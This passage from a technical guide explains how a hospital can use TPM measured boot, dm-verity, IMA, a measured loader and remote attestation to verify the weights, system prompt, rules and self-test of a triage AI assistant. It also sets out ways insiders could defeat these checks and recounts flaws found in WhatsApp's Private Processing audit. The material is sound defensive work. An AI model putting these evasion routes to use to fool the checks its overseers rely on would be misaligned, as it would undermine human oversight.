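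| 9 | GRUB, kernel, systemd | Files that GRUB reads, the initial file system, identity of systemd's extra registers | Kernel update |
| 10 | IMA | Hashes of files opened while the system runs | Ordinary use |
| 11 | systemd | Parts of a unified kernel image (explained below), stages of the start-up | Kernel update |
| 12 | systemd | Command line and credentials from outside that image | Typed-in option |
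| 13 | systemd | Extensions to the initial file system | Added extension |
| 14 | shim | Certificates and hashes that the machine's owner has added | Newly added certificate |
| 15 | systemd | Identity of the machine and its file systems, a value derived from the disk encryption key | Reinstallation |

PCRs 16 and 23 are unsuitable for pinning because software can reset them at any time.

Real machines depart from the profile. It forbids measuring clocks or serial numbers into PCR 1, because identical servers would then have different values. But the UAPI Group lists serial numbers among the register's typical contents, and the systemd manual mentions systems that measure the current processor voltage and temperature there. On such a server, PCR 1 may never have the same value twice. Many firmwares also fail to measure some of the hardware description, so systemd measures it itself.

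### One file for the kernel and one hash for the disk

On many Linux systems, each machine builds its own initial file system, so two servers with the same software can have different hashes. A unified kernel image avoids this by packing the kernel, the initial file system, the command line and a few smaller items into a single UEFI program. The supplier builds this program once, and one signature covers all of it.

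When the firmware starts the image, it measures the whole file into PCR 4. A small program at the front of the image, systemd-stub, then measures each part into PCR 11, with one extend for the part's name and one for its contents, so an image with four measured parts produces eight extends. The second measurement is useful because PCR 4 also records boot attempts and any separate loader, while PCR 11 depends only on the image and how far start-up has progressed. At set points during start-up, systemd extends PCR 11 with a short word such as "enter-initrd" or "ready", which adds four more extends by the time the server is ready for work. Anyone comparing PCR 11 values therefore has to know which stage they come from.

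The image is still much smaller than the operating system on the disk. To cover the operating system as well, the supplier can use dm-verity, a kernel feature that protects a read-only disk image with a hash tree like the one in the manifest. The supplier's build tool divides the disk image into 4 KB blocks and hashes each one. A block holds 128 hashes of 32 bytes, so a 20 GB disk image with about 4.9 million blocks needs about 38,000 blocks of hashes. Hashing those blocks gives about 300 more, then 3, then 1, and the hash of that last block is the root hash. The tree adds less than 1% to the size of the disk image.

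The supplier puts the root hash on the command line inside the unified kernel image. Whenever a program reads a block from the disk, the kernel hashes the block and checks it against the tree, up to the root hash. If a single byte has changed, the program gets a read error instead of the data. PCR 11 thus fixes the kernel image, the kernel image fixes the root hash, and the root hash fixes all 20 GB, without anyone having to hash the whole disk at start-up. (The model files can go on a second disk image of the same kind.)

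The protection covers only the read-only disk image. Logs and referral letters need a writable partition, and if a program on the protected image loads its configuration from there, a matching root hash does not establish how the program will behave.

systemd also records the root hash of each dm-verity image that it activates. As a TPM has only 24 PCRs, it keeps this record in an extra register that it creates in the TPM for the purpose. Anyone with access to the TPM can delete such a register and create a new one, which would wipe the record. systemd therefore puts the register's identity into PCR 9 and lets only the initial file system make the first entry. A verifier that wants this record has to request it separately, because an ordinary quote covers only the PCRs.

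### Recorded and computed values

The reviewer can obtain the expected values in two ways. The first is to start a known-good machine, read its registers and save its event log. This takes a few minutes and works for any register whose value stays the same from one start to the next. But if someone had already altered the server's firmware when the reviewer read PCR 0, the reviewer would approve the altered firmware, and every later check would pass. Recorded values are also specific to the hardware. Even moving a card to another slot can change the order of the measurements and so the value of PCR 2.

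Alternatively, the reviewer can compute the values from the released files. For PCR 11, systemd-measure does this. According to its manual page, it starts from a zero register and repeats the operations that systemd-stub performs at start-up. The reviewer can run it on a separate computer before the image reaches the server, and anyone with the same files will get the same result. Related tools can predict PCR 4 from the boot files and PCR 7 from the secure-boot settings.

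Computing the expected values is better for trust than recording them, and usually better for upkeep too. The values for a new kernel can be computed before the update reaches the hospital, whereas recording them requires someone to install the update on a trusted machine first.

Computing the expected values works less well for PCRs 0 and 2, because the reviewer seldom knows exactly what the maker's firmware measures. TianoCore's *Overview*, from an open-source UEFI project, describes a draft specification that requires makers to supply reference values with each platform. The systemd manual recommends recording the firmware's values only if the maker has not provided suitable data. If the hospital has to record them, it should at least compare them with those of a second server of the same model from a different source. A mismatch with the computed values is also weak evidence of tampering.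 The documentation for Dasharo, an open-source firmware, notes that programs started by the firmware add their own measurements, so some registers may differ from the expected values even when nothing is wrong with the firmware.

### Comparing values remotely and sealing a key locally

In remote pinning, a verifier compares each quote with a list of accepted values. In local pinning, the TPM checks its registers before it releases a key. Software seals the key beforehand, which means encrypting it so that only this TPM can recover it, and only when the registers hold the expected values.

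The UAPI Group points out that sealing a key requires register values that someone can calculate in advance, while a verifier can accept unpredictable values as long as a log records the measurements that produced them. PCR 10, for example, is unpredictable because its value depends on the order in which programs open files.

Suppose the triage model is on an encrypted partition and the TPM has sealed the key to the reviewed kernel. If an engineer starts the server with another kernel, the TPM withholds the key and the assistant cannot load its model. This works without a network connection or a verifier, and it prevents the assistant from running instead of only reporting the change.

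Sealing the model's key achieves little against the supplier, though. An engineer who wants to run the 4-bit model can copy it to an unencrypted partition and run it without the key. Sealing works better with something the supplier can't replace, such as the credential that the assistant needs to fetch referral letters. Even then, the TPM checks the register values only when it releases the credential. An engineer with full rights could copy the credential out of memory during an approved start and use it later under any kernel. The hospital therefore still needs remote comparison to find out which version is running.

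### How the TPM checks the registers before it releases a key

The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2016) defines the TPM's commands, including a family for setting conditions on a key. Each condition feeds into a running hash, the policy digest, which starts at zero. The command for register values is PolicyPCR, and it updates the digest *p* as follows:

$$p_{new} = H\big(p_{old} \,\|\, CC_{PolicyPCR} \,\|\, sel \,\|\, H(PCR_i \,\|\, PCR_j \,\|\, \dots)\big)$$

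Here $CC_{PolicyPCR}$ is a fixed number that identifies the command, *sel* is the list of selected registers, and the inner hash covers those registers' values joined end to end.

To seal the credential to PCRs 7 and 11, the hospital's administrator calculates *p* from the expected values and stores the result with the sealed credential. At the next start, a program in the initial file system opens a session with the TPM and sends it the PolicyPCR command. The TPM calculates *p* for the session from the actual values in its registers, not from values supplied by the program, and releases the credential only if the result equals the stored one.

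The administrator chooses where the expected values come from. The command-line tool described in Arch Linux's *tpm2_policypcr(1)* accepts a file of register values or their combined hash. If given neither, it reads the TPM's current values, which is quick but seals the credential to whatever the server is running at the time.

A register might also change between the check and the release. In reference code from the Trusted Computing Group (2014), the TPM records the value of a counter of register changes at the first check and returns an error if the counter has changed by a later check in the same session. The administrator can also use the stages in PCR 11 to limit when the credential is available. If the expected value is the one for the initial file system, programs that start later can't obtain the credential from the TPM, because systemd has extended the register by then.

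### Accepting values that a named authority has signed

With PolicyPCR alone, every kernel update changes the expected value, so the administrator has to seal the credential again. Another command, PolicyOR, allows a list of alternatives, for example the current kernel and the next one. But the list is fixed when the administrator seals the credential, so it only helps with updates already prepared by then.

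PolicyAuthorize replaces the list with a public key. The stored digest then depends on the key and not on any register value:

$$p_{new} = H\big(H(0 \,\|\, CC_{PolicyAuthorize} \,\|\, name_K) \,\|\, ref\big)$$

In this formula, $name_K$ is a hash that identifies the public key *K*, and *ref* is an optional label that can restrict a signature to one purpose. At start-up, the program runs PolicyPCR, which gives a digest for the current register values. It then presents a signature over that digest and the label. If the signature is valid under *K*, the TPM replaces the digest with the value from the formula. That value is the same for every set of register values that the holder of the private key has signed, so a new kernel needs only a new signature.

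systemd-measure can produce such signatures for PCR 11, and a companion tool puts them into the unified kernel image. (The signature stays out of the measurement, since it would otherwise have to cover itself.) Whoever holds the private key decides which kernels can obtain the credential. In the example it should be the reviewer, because a supplier with the key could sign an image that nobody had examined.

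A signature of this kind has no expiry date. If the reviewer signs a kernel in January and someone finds a serious flaw in it in March, the January signature still works and an engineer can go back to the flawed kernel. The PolicyAuthorizeNV command addresses this by keeping the accepted policy in the TPM's permanent memory. Once an administrator replaces that policy, the old kernel no longer qualifies.

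systemd-pcrlock, which the systemd manual still describes as experimental, works this way. It predicts the register values for the next start and writes the resulting policy into the TPM. To change the policy, it needs a PIN, which it normally generates itself and keeps on the server in encrypted form. This is convenient for someone who manages their own laptop. On the hospital's server it would let an engineer with full rights, working from an approved start, approve the next kernel without asking the reviewer.

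### Which registers to pin on the triage server

If the firmware starts the unified kernel image directly, without GRUB or shim, pinning PCR 11 alone does not show which kernel was loaded. Its expected value identifies the image and is easy to compute, but the register starts at zero and the firmware never extends it. A hostile boot loader could therefore extend it with the approved hashes, reach the approved value, and then load a different kernel. According to systemd's documentation, other registers are meant to reveal an operating system that extends PCR 11 incorrectly.

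One such register is PCR 4, where the firmware would have recorded the hostile loader's hash. PCR 7 gives weaker protection. It shows that secure boot was on and which certificates approved the programs, but any loader with a signature from the same certificate leaves it unchanged, including the kind of outdated loader that BlackLotus used. The hospital could improve on this by removing the standard certificates and accepting only one whose private key the reviewer holds. (Graphics cards often have option ROMs signed under the standard certificates, so the reviewer would have to approve those programs individually or the cards might not start.)

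PCRs 12 and 13 record command lines, credentials and extensions that come from outside the image. Nobody should add any of these on the triage server, so both registers should contain only the separator that systemd puts into them.

For remote comparison I would therefore have the verifier pin PCRs 0, 2, 4, 7, 11, 12 and 13.

PCRs 1, 3 and 5 change too often to have fixed expected values, but their event log entries are still worth checking because a changed firmware setting may show up only in PCR 1.

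The sealed credential needs a shorter list, because a mistake there stops the service. Two reasonable choices are:

- strict: exact values for PCRs 0, 4, 7, 11, 12 and 13;
- flexible: exact values for PCRs 7, 12 and 13, and any value of PCR 11 that the reviewer has signed.

### What updates break

The table shows how routine changes affect both choices and the remote check, assuming no preparation beyond what the first column mentions.

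| Change | Registers affected | Strict sealing | Flexible sealing | Remote verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server firmware update | 0, often 1 | Credential stays sealed | Credential available | Mismatch in PCR 0 |
| New option ROM on a graphics card | 2 | Credential available | Credential available | Mismatch in PCR 2 |
| New kernel image, signed by the reviewer | 4 and 11 | Credential stays sealed | Credential available | Mismatch in PCRs 4 and 11 until the verifier has the new values |
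| New kernel image without that signature | 4 and 11 | Credential stays sealed | Credential stays sealed | Mismatch in PCRs 4 and 11 |
| Longer secure-boot revocation list | 7 | Credential stays sealed | Credential stays sealed | Mismatch in PCR 7 |
| Added partition | 5 | Credential available | Credential available | No mismatch |

Adding entries to the revocation list makes the server safer, but it also changes PCR 7, which breaks both kinds of sealing. The administrator can avoid this by predicting the new PCR 7 value and sealing the credential to it before installing the updated list.

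The two kinds of pinning also fail in different ways. When a credential won't unseal, the server restarts but the assistant cannot fetch letters. The TPM reports only that the policy failed, not which register caused the failure, because the policy digest combines all the register values. If the administrator also sealed the system disk's encryption key this way, the server stops even earlier and waits for a recovery key. The hospital should keep that recovery key away from the supplier, since anyone who has it can bypass the pin.

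If remote attestation finds a mismatch, the assistant keeps running unless the hospital has decided otherwise, and the security team sees which register differs. To find the cause, the team needs both the current event log and the one from before the change. The *Host Platform Configuration PCR 1 Interpretation Guide* from ZEDEDA, a company that manages remote computers, says that without both logs it can be hard to identify what changed in PCR 1. The verifier should therefore store the log from the last good start, which will also help with sealing failures.

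The systemd manual recommends removing the firmware's expected register values before a firmware update, refreshing the policy, and letting a service record the new values at the next start. This temporarily loosens the check, and whatever firmware is running at that start becomes the approved one. For the triage server, the reviewer should therefore get the new values from the maker or from a separate test machine.

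### Exact values and rules for log entries

Exact register values are easy to check and unambiguous, but the number of acceptable values can grow quickly. If a server has five cards and the hospital accepts two versions of each card's option ROM, PCR 2 has 2⁵ = 32 acceptable values. If the verifier instead checks that the log matches the quoted registers and then examines each log entry, it needs only the ten accepted hashes.

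Rules can also check for what the hospital cares about. A verifier could accept any revocation list that contains every entry in the reviewed list, so added entries would no longer cause an alarm. It could ignore the processor temperature in PCR 1 but reject a start in which the firmware's debugging mode was on. The profile requires the firmware to record the use of that mode in PCR 7.

If the verifier skips entries it doesn't recognise, it may skip an attacker's boot loader. It is safer to reject any entry that no rule covers. Similarly, systemd-pcrlock makes no prediction for a register with unrecognised measurements.

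A rule must also use the parts of the log that the registers protect. Each entry has a hash, which goes into the register, and descriptive data, which the hash may not cover. For the revocation list, the hash covers the data, so the verifier can trust the list in the log after hashing it and checking that the result matches. For a boot loader, the hash covers the program, but the data records where the program was loaded from. Someone could edit that location in the log without changing any register, so the rule has to identify the loader by its hash and not by a location such as "the first disk".

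The TPM cannot apply rules like these when it releases a key, because it holds only the registers, not the log. systemd-pcrlock works around this by calculating every register value that the accepted versions of each component can produce, then creating a policy that lists those exact values.

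## Extending the measurement to weights, prompts, rules and test sets

The registers pinned for the triage server identify its firmware, kernel and read-only disk image, but not its prompt, because the assistant reads the prompt after the measured boot has ended. Suppose the supplier keeps the system prompt in a database on the writable partition, and the inference program downloads the rule file from the supplier's website every morning. An engineer can change both the prompt and the rules and restart the server, and every pinned register will still have its approved value.

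Several methods extend the measurement to weights, prompts, rules and test sets. They differ in the resources they require and the changes they fail to detect, and the triage server needs more than one of them.

### Hashing files as programs open them

The Linux kernel already contains a tool for this, the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). Sokolov names it as the available route to measuring a real model file. It works in four steps:

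1. A program asks the kernel to open a file.
2. The kernel checks IMA's policy, a list of rules about what to measure.
3. If a rule covers the file, the kernel hashes all of it, adds the hash and the file's location to a log, and extends PCR 10.
4. The program gets the file.

If the file changes and a program opens it again, the kernel adds a new entry. IMA can therefore detect an edit made months after the last restart, which the boot measurements cannot do.

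IMA's built-in policy measures programs, the libraries they load, and the files that the administrator account opens for reading. Inference programs usually run under a less privileged account, so on the triage server this policy would measure the inference program but not the weights, the prompt or the rules. The supplier has to add a policy rule that covers everything on the model's partition. The policy file should be stored on the read-only image, because otherwise an engineer could remove that policy rule.

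Most of the work falls to the verifier. Because PCR 10 has no predictable value, the verifier has to replay the log and check each entry. On a busy server the log can run to thousands of entries, nearly all of them unrelated to the AI system.

IMA also measures only files, so its log has no entry for environment variables or for rules that a program receives over the network and loads straight into memory. The hash of a database file can't be used to check a prompt stored in it, because the file changes whenever any of its other records does. If one program is writing to a file while another reads it, IMA logs a violation instead of a usable hash.

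### A read-only image for the model files

The supplier can instead put the weights, tokenizer, prompt and rules on a second dm-verity image and add its root hash to the kernel's command line. PCR 11 then covers the model files as well as the operating system, so the verifier doesn't need to check another register or evaluate a log.

The hash tree for 140 GB of weights takes up about 1.1 GB. It has about 34.2 million leaves, one for each 4 KiB block. At 32 bytes each, the leaves take up 1.09 GB, and the levels above them add less than 10 MB.

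The server doesn't have to hash all the weights before it starts the assistant, because the kernel checks each block when a program reads it. These checks also catch changes made after start-up, which a single hash at start-up would miss. If someone alters a block on the disk, the next program to read that block from the disk gets an error.

The main drawback is that updates are laborious. Changing one word of the prompt requires a new image with a new root hash, and therefore a new unified kernel image, a new signature from the reviewer, new expected values and a restart. This is acceptable for weights that change once a year but tiresome for a prompt that changes every month. Putting the prompt and rules in a separate small image would save the supplier from rebuilding the large one, but each change would still require a new kernel image and a restart.

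A setting on the writable partition can also point the inference program to a different prompt file, in which case the image is correct but unused, and PCR 11 still matches.

### A loader that measures before it hands anything over

A small program, the measured loader, can cover material from any source, including databases and websites. It sits on the read-only image, so PCR 11 already covers it. At each start it does the following:

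1. It reads the prompt from the database, downloads the rule file, and collects the decoding settings, the environment variables and the other items on the manifest. It copies them into memory that other programs cannot change.
2. It hashes each copy. This gives the manifest's hashes h1 to h12.
3. It combines them into S, the value for the whole running system.
4. It extends a register with S and writes the twelve hashes to a log.
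5. It starts the inference program with the copies it has just hashed and with only the listed environment variables.

In step 5 the loader must give the inference program the copies it hashed, not their original locations. Otherwise an engineer could change the database record after the loader hashes it and before the program reads it. The inference program must also have no direct access to the prompt database or the rule website, or it could fetch new instructions after the check.

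The loader spends nearly all its time hashing the weights, and this time equals their size divided by the hashing speed. Assuming roughly 1.5 GB per second for one server processor core with built-in SHA-256 instructions, and 0.4 GB per second for one without them, the 140 GB would take about 93 seconds or just under six minutes. Real speeds vary, and the command `openssl speed` measures them on a given machine. Extra cores speed up a hash tree but not a plain hash of one long file, where each step needs the result of the previous one. With a hash tree, eight of the faster cores could finish in 12 seconds, but only if the disk delivered 12 GB per second, so in practice the disk would limit the speed.

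The hospital can avoid the wait by combining the two methods. The weights go on the dm-verity image, and the loader uses that image's root hash as h1, provided the reviewer recorded the same kind of hash in the manifest. The loader then hashes only the frequently changed items itself, which takes a fraction of a second if the guideline index is small.

The loader has a serious weakness, because the TPM cannot check where S came from. An engineer who can log in with full rights before the loader runs could stop the loader, send the approved S to the TPM by hand, and start the inference program with any prompt. An engineer who logs in later could restart the program with different instructions, and the register would stay the same. IMA helps only partly. It would record a program that the server had not run before, or a new prompt file in a folder that its policy covers, but it adds no entry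 when someone restarts a program it has already measured.

So the read-only image has to start the loader before it allows any login, and it should give the supplier's engineers no account with full rights. They would maintain the server by sending new images. Some suppliers will resist this, since many of them now fix problems by logging in.

The hospital can add a second obstacle by sealing the credential for fetching referral letters to the loader's register as well as to the boot registers. The loader extends the register with S, obtains the credential from the TPM, and then extends the register again with a fixed closing value. After that, the TPM will not release the credential until the next restart. An engineer who then starts the program by hand cannot use it to fetch letters unless they have copied the credential out of memory.

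With this arrangement the assistant stops working as soon as S is wrong, so the hospital needs another way to handle the letters. Trzupek notes that disabling the model in an MRI scanner during a procedure could endanger the patient. He recommends enforcing the check at start-up and when releasing keys, with a clinically safe fallback ready. For the triage assistant, the fallback is a person who reads the letters.

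### Choosing the register

The loader needs a register that software cannot reset and that no other program uses. Few registers meet both conditions on the triage server, which starts without GRUB or shim.

| PCRs | Who extends them on this server | Suitable for S? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | Mainly the firmware | No, because the firmware's entries would mix with S |
| 8 | Nobody (GRUB on other machines) | Yes |
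| 9 | The kernel and systemd | No |
| 10 | IMA, if it is switched on | No, because the value would be unpredictable |
| 11 to 13, 15 | systemd | No, because an update to systemd could change the value |
| 14 | Nobody (shim on other machines) | Yes |
| 16, 23 | Any program | No, because any program can also reset them |
| 17 to 22 | Reserved for a special launch that restarts the measurements on a running machine | No, because that launch resets them |

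A resettable register would make the check worthless. An engineer could run the assistant with an altered prompt, reset PCR 16, extend it with the approved S, and wait for the verifier's next request. The quote would carry a genuine TPM signature and the expected value.

Registers that belong to the firmware cause a different problem. In his experiment on an emulated TPM, Sokolov put the stand-in for the model in PCR 3, which worked because no firmware was using that register. On a real PC, the firmware records the settings of plug-in cards there, followed by the separator. The final value would then depend on both the cards and the model, so a changed disk-array setting and a swapped model would both cause a mismatch in PCR 3. The verifier would have to check the log to tell them apart, and the reviewer could not calculate an expected value without knowing the exact hardware.

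PCR 8 is a reasonable choice for the triage server, and the verifier pins it along with the other registers on its list. Any program with access to the TPM can still extend PCR 8 after the loader has finished. That would cause a false alarm, but it could not turn a wrong value into the approved one.

### Following a one-word change

Suppose the system prompt is a 2,140-byte text file on the writable partition, and one line reads "If unsure, choose urgent". An engineer changes "urgent" to "routine", which makes the file one byte longer.

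At first nothing happens. The inference program is still using the copy that the loader gave it at the last start, so it follows the reviewed prompt, and PCR 8 correctly matches. (Prompts that change while the assistant is running need other measures.)

At the next restart, the firmware, kernel image and disk image are unchanged, so PCRs 0, 2, 4, 7, 11, 12 and 13 reach their approved values. The loader then hashes the edited file and gets h8′ instead of h8, so the manifest's hash tree gives S′ instead of S.

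The loader extends PCR 8 with S′ and asks for the credential. The TPM compares the register with the sealed policy and refuses, because the policy expects $H(0 \,\|\, S)$ and the register contains $H(0 \,\|\, S')$. The loader then adds the closing value *z*, and the register ends at

$$PCR_8 = H\big(H(0 \,\|\, S') \,\|\, z\big)$$

When the verifier next requests a quote, it finds that one of the eight registers doesn't match. It takes the twelve hashes from the loader's log, recomputes S′ and the register value, and confirms that the log agrees with the quote. It then compares the twelve hashes with the manifest and finds that only h8, the hash of the system prompt, differs. This tells the security team that someone changed the system prompt and nothing else on the list. To see the new wording, the team has to get the file and compare it with the reviewed copy.

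If the prompt had been on the dm-verity image, the engineer would have had to build a new image to make this edit, and that would have changed the values in PCRs 4 and 11.

### Runtime registers in a protected virtual machine

The same loader works in a confidential virtual machine on Intel TDX, where it extends one of the four runtime measurement registers instead of a PCR. By common convention, the virtual firmware and the operating system's start-up use the first three and leave the fourth for applications, so choosing a register is easier than choosing a PCR on a PC. Extending the register adds almost no overhead.

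The processor's protection also guards against changes to the weights in memory after the loader has hashed them, which someone with full rights could make on the hospital's own server. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the host machine but cannot write to the virtual machine's protected memory. Under that assumption, a program inside the virtual machine can load a file completely, hash it once and rely on the result for as long as the file stays in memory. If the file stays on the host's disk, the program has to measure each part as it reads it, because the host could change the rest at any time.

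The protection works only against access from outside the virtual machine. If the supplier's engineers can log in to it, they can bypass the loader, just as they could on the hospital's server.

Chantasantitam and colleagues instead put their measurements in the field of the attestation report that the virtual machine fills with its own data. This is convenient because each report can describe one operation, such as a fine-tuning run or a chat session. But the program that requests the report supplies the contents of that field and can supply something different for the next report. A runtime register keeps a trace of everything that software has added to it since the machine started, so it is safer for measuring a prompt that should stay the same until the next restart.

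### Accepting whatever the reviewer has signed

Every method so far requires a new expected value whenever the prompt changes. The supplier can avoid this by measuring the rule for accepting prompts instead of the prompts themselves. The supplier puts the reviewer's public key on the read-only image, along with a program that refuses any prompt or rule file without a valid signature under that key. PCR 11 covers both. When the reviewer approves and signs a new prompt, the server can load it without a new image or a new expected value.

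IMA can also do part of this. In its appraisal mode, the kernel will not open a file without a valid signature, and the policy can require a valid signature for every file in a given folder.

The drawback is that a match shows that the server would accept only signed prompts, but not which prompt it is using. As with signed kernels, old signatures also stay valid, so an engineer could restore a prompt that the reviewer has since corrected without changing any register.

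An expiry date limits this only if the engineer cannot turn back the server's clock. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper on a service that runs language models in confidential virtual machines, describes one solution. The processor provides a time counter that the host cannot influence, and the virtual machine sets it at start-up from an authenticated time server. On the hospital's server, anyone with full rights can set the clock. A simpler solution is to store a minimum version number on the read-only image and have the program reject any prompt below it, although raising the minimum requires a new image.

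A signature must also cover the file's purpose. IMA's signature covers a file's contents but not its name, so an engineer could save another hospital department's approved rule file under the name of the triage rules, and the signature would still be valid. The reviewer should therefore sign a short statement containing the file's hash, purpose, version and hospital, and the program should check all four.

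Checking the signature and also recording the hash is better still. The loader verifies the prompt's signature, extends PCR 8 as before, and logs what it accepted. The verifier can then accept any log entry that the reviewer has signed and still see which prompt is running. PCR 8 no longer has a single fixed value, so the verifier has to check the loader's log, but that log has only twelve hashes, not thousands like IMA's.

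### Unmeasured configuration in WhatsApp's Private Processing

Private Processing, the service described in Meta's white paper, can summarise WhatsApp users' messages without Meta being able to read them. The user's phone checks an attestation before it sends anything. In February 2025, before the service launched, six consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits examined it with access to the source code and to running machines. Their report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), lists 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. Two of the eight would have let an attacker run their own code in a virtual machine that still passed attestation.

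The first involved an ordinary configuration file. At start-up, the virtual machine copied settings and certificates from a disk image that the host supplied and no measurement covered. One of the files set environment variables for a service. On Linux, the `LD_PRELOAD` variable makes a program load an extra library before its others. An insider could point this variable to a malicious library, disguise the library as one of the JSON files that the machine would copy, and have it run with full rights. In the scenario that Hess and colleagues describe, the library replaces the main service with a copy that leaks users' messages through the logs. The attestation would still pass, because everything it measured was genuine.

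Meta now allows only a fixed set of variables in that file. Each value can have at most 50 characters, all of them letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes. This stops the attack, because a file path needs a slash. But the fix only checks the form of the values and does not measure them. If one of the permitted variables chose between two rule files, an insider could still switch from one to the other with a value that passes the check. The fix is adequate for Meta's main concern, which was code that could steal messages. The hospital is also concerned about which rules are in force, so its loader should measure the environment variables (h7 in the manifest) as well as restrict them.

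The second problem was in the ACPI tables, which describe a machine's hardware to the operating system and can include small programs that run during start-up. In a virtual machine, the host supplies these tables, and the launch measurement did not cover them because they were not part of the machine's initial memory. The consultants wrote a table for an invented device and started a virtual machine with it. The table wrote a value of their choice into the machine's memory. A real attacker could have used the same method to reach messages or keys.

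Meta fixed this by putting the expected hash of the tables into the launch measurement and adding a boot loader that checks the supplied tables against it. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the boot loader as verifying signatures, but the fix review in the audit report describes it as comparing hashes. Unlike a hash comparison, signature verification could accept more than one version of the tables.

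Trail of Bits advises that a protected environment should either measure each piece of data it loads or treat that data as potentially hostile. The triage server has to treat the referral letters as potentially hostile, but it can measure the prompt, the rules and the settings.

### When the check itself was faulty

Meta did measure some model files and prompts, and it registers these in a transparency log run by Cloudflare. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), from a separate review of the same service, confirms that the log includes hashes of language-model prompts. The virtual machine checks its files against proofs from the log. This check is a version of the signed policy described above.

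When the consultants altered a file so that it no longer matched, the checking program reported an error and stopped, and the main service then started anyway. The configuration made systemd run the check first, but the tool that built the disk image had not applied the instruction that would have made the main service depend on the result. Users had no way to notice. Meta added the missing dependency, and a later test confirmed that the service no longer starts after a failed check.

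A demonstration in which everything matches would not have exposed this fault. Hess and colleagues recommend deliberately altering each type of file and confirming that start-up fails. Before it relies on the loader, the hospital should change one word of the prompt, restart the server, and confirm that PCR 8 changes and the TPM withholds the credential. It should then repeat the test for the other eleven entries.

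The other fault was in how Meta hashed a folder of files. The method hashed the contents of each file, put the results in alphabetical order of the file names, and hashed them together, but left out the names. Hess and colleagues give an example with two prompts, one for long conversations and one for short ones. An insider could rename the file with the long prompt to a name the service ignores, as long as it still came first alphabetically, and give the old name to the file with the short prompt. The hash would stay the same, but the service would use the short prompt for long conversations.

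The report's executive summary lists this issue as resolved, but the finding itself and the detailed fix review mark it as unresolved. In the fix review, Meta is quoted as saying it left the issue because these files cannot run unmeasured code and internal controls make the attack harder. That addresses the worry about stolen messages, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which prompt the model is following, because renaming two text files involves no code.

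The triage manifest avoids the problem at the top level because each of the twelve hashes has a fixed position, and the loader uses whatever is in position h8 as the prompt. But some entries cover several files. If h9 covers one rule file for adults and another for children, the reviewer has to include the file names in the hash. Hess and colleagues suggest packing the folder into an archive that preserves the names, then hashing the archive.

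### Measuring a self-test

The hospital may also want the assistant to test itself each time it starts by sorting a few letters with known answers. This could reveal faults that hashes don't detect, such as a failing graphics card. The reviewer's 300 secret letters are unsuitable for this because anyone who controls the server could read them. The reviewer would have to provide a separate set, say 40 letters, and accept that the supplier will see them.

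Without measurement, the supplier could adjust the test to fit the system. Suppose the 4-bit copy of the model gets five of the 40 letters wrong. An engineer could replace those five with easy ones, and the self-test would report a perfect score. To prevent this, the loader can hash the 40 letters, the expected answers and the scoring program, and extend PCR 8 with the result *t* after S. The final value then becomes

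$$PCR_8 = H\big(H(H(0 \,\|\, S) \,\|\, t) \,\|\, z\big)$$

and a match shows that the reviewed self-test was on the machine, with the reviewed answers and scoring rule.

A matching PCR 8 value doesn't show that the assistant was ever tested on the letters. The loader hashes them before anything uses them, so the value is the same whether the assistant sorts all 40 correctly, gets half wrong, or never receives them. A file called "results" on the server also proves little, since an engineer could have written it by hand.

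A technique used by Chantasantitam and colleagues narrows the gap. For data sets too large for protected memory, their system measures each record when a program reads it and combines the hashes in a way that ignores their order. In a simplified example, three letters have the hashes 12, 30 and 50, and the program adds them and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The total is 92 in any order, but 42 if the program skips the third letter. Real versions use far larger numbers so that nobody can find a different set of letters with the same total. In the self-test, this would show that a measured program had read all 40 letters. But a program can read a letter without passing it to the model, so evidence of the score has to come from a measured test program that records the answers as the model gives them.

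## Requesting a quote and judging it

The triage server's registers now cover everything from the firmware to the system prompt. But the hospital has to get the register values from a machine that the supplier's engineers maintain, so its verifier should not trust anything the server sends until a check confirms it.

### The exchange

The verifier and the server go through five steps:

1. The verifier generates a random 32-byte nonce, stores it, and sends it to the server with a list of the registers it wants.
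2. A program on the server, usually called the agent, passes the nonce and the list to the TPM.
3. The TPM hashes the listed registers together and signs the result, along with the nonce, using the attestation key.
4. The agent returns the quote, its signature, the individual register values, the firmware's event log and the measured loader's log of twelve hashes.
5. The verifier checks all of this and issues a result.

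The list should contain the eight pinned registers (PCRs 0, 2, 4, 7, 8, 11, 12 and 13) and PCRs 1, 3 and 5. For the last three, the verifier evaluates only the log entries, but it needs the signed register values to confirm that nobody has edited those entries.

The hospital doesn't have to trust the agent, because the verifier's checks detect any change to the quote or the log, though the agent can still fail to respond.

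The quote is a short structure that begins with a four-byte marker, which the TPM puts on data it has generated itself. The remaining fields are a code for the type of structure, the name of the signing key, the nonce, the TPM's clock and restart counters, its firmware version, the list of registers and their combined hash.

### Seven checks

| Check | What gets through without it |
|---|---|
| 1. Key certificate: the attestation key belongs to the right TPM, and its certificate is still valid | A program could create its own key and sign any values it liked |
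| 2. Signature, marker and type | An engineer could edit the combined hash in a genuine quote |
| 3. Nonce | A quote from the week of the review would pass for years |
| 4. Registers: the list is the one requested, the values hash to the signed digest, and the pinned ones match | A genuine, fresh quote from a server running the 4-bit model would pass |
| 5. Replay of the log | The server could send a log saved on a good day |
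| 6. Comparison of each log entry with the manifest and the verifier's rules | A correct log of an unapproved setting would pass |
| 7. Restart counters and clock | The server could run another version between two requests |

Issuers can revoke certificates, so the first check includes asking the issuer whether it has done so. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which documents the equivalent check for graphics cards, classifies certificates as valid, expired, invalid or revoked. The revocation query includes its own nonce so that an attacker can't reuse an answer from before the revocation.

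The second check needs both the marker and the signature. The TPM will sign outside data unless it begins with the marker, so an engineer could write a fake quote with four other bytes in the marker's place and get a real signature for it. A verifier that checked only the signature would accept the fake. AlmaLinux's *Add support for hashed qualifying data in IAK certification*, a patch to the attestation system Keylime, includes code that checks the marker and type of a similar structure before reading the rest.

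In the fourth check, a verifier might compare each register it receives with the expected value without checking the list of registers the quote covers. If the agent then asked the TPM to quote only PCRs 0 and 2, both would match, and the server would pass without the verifier checking its prompt.

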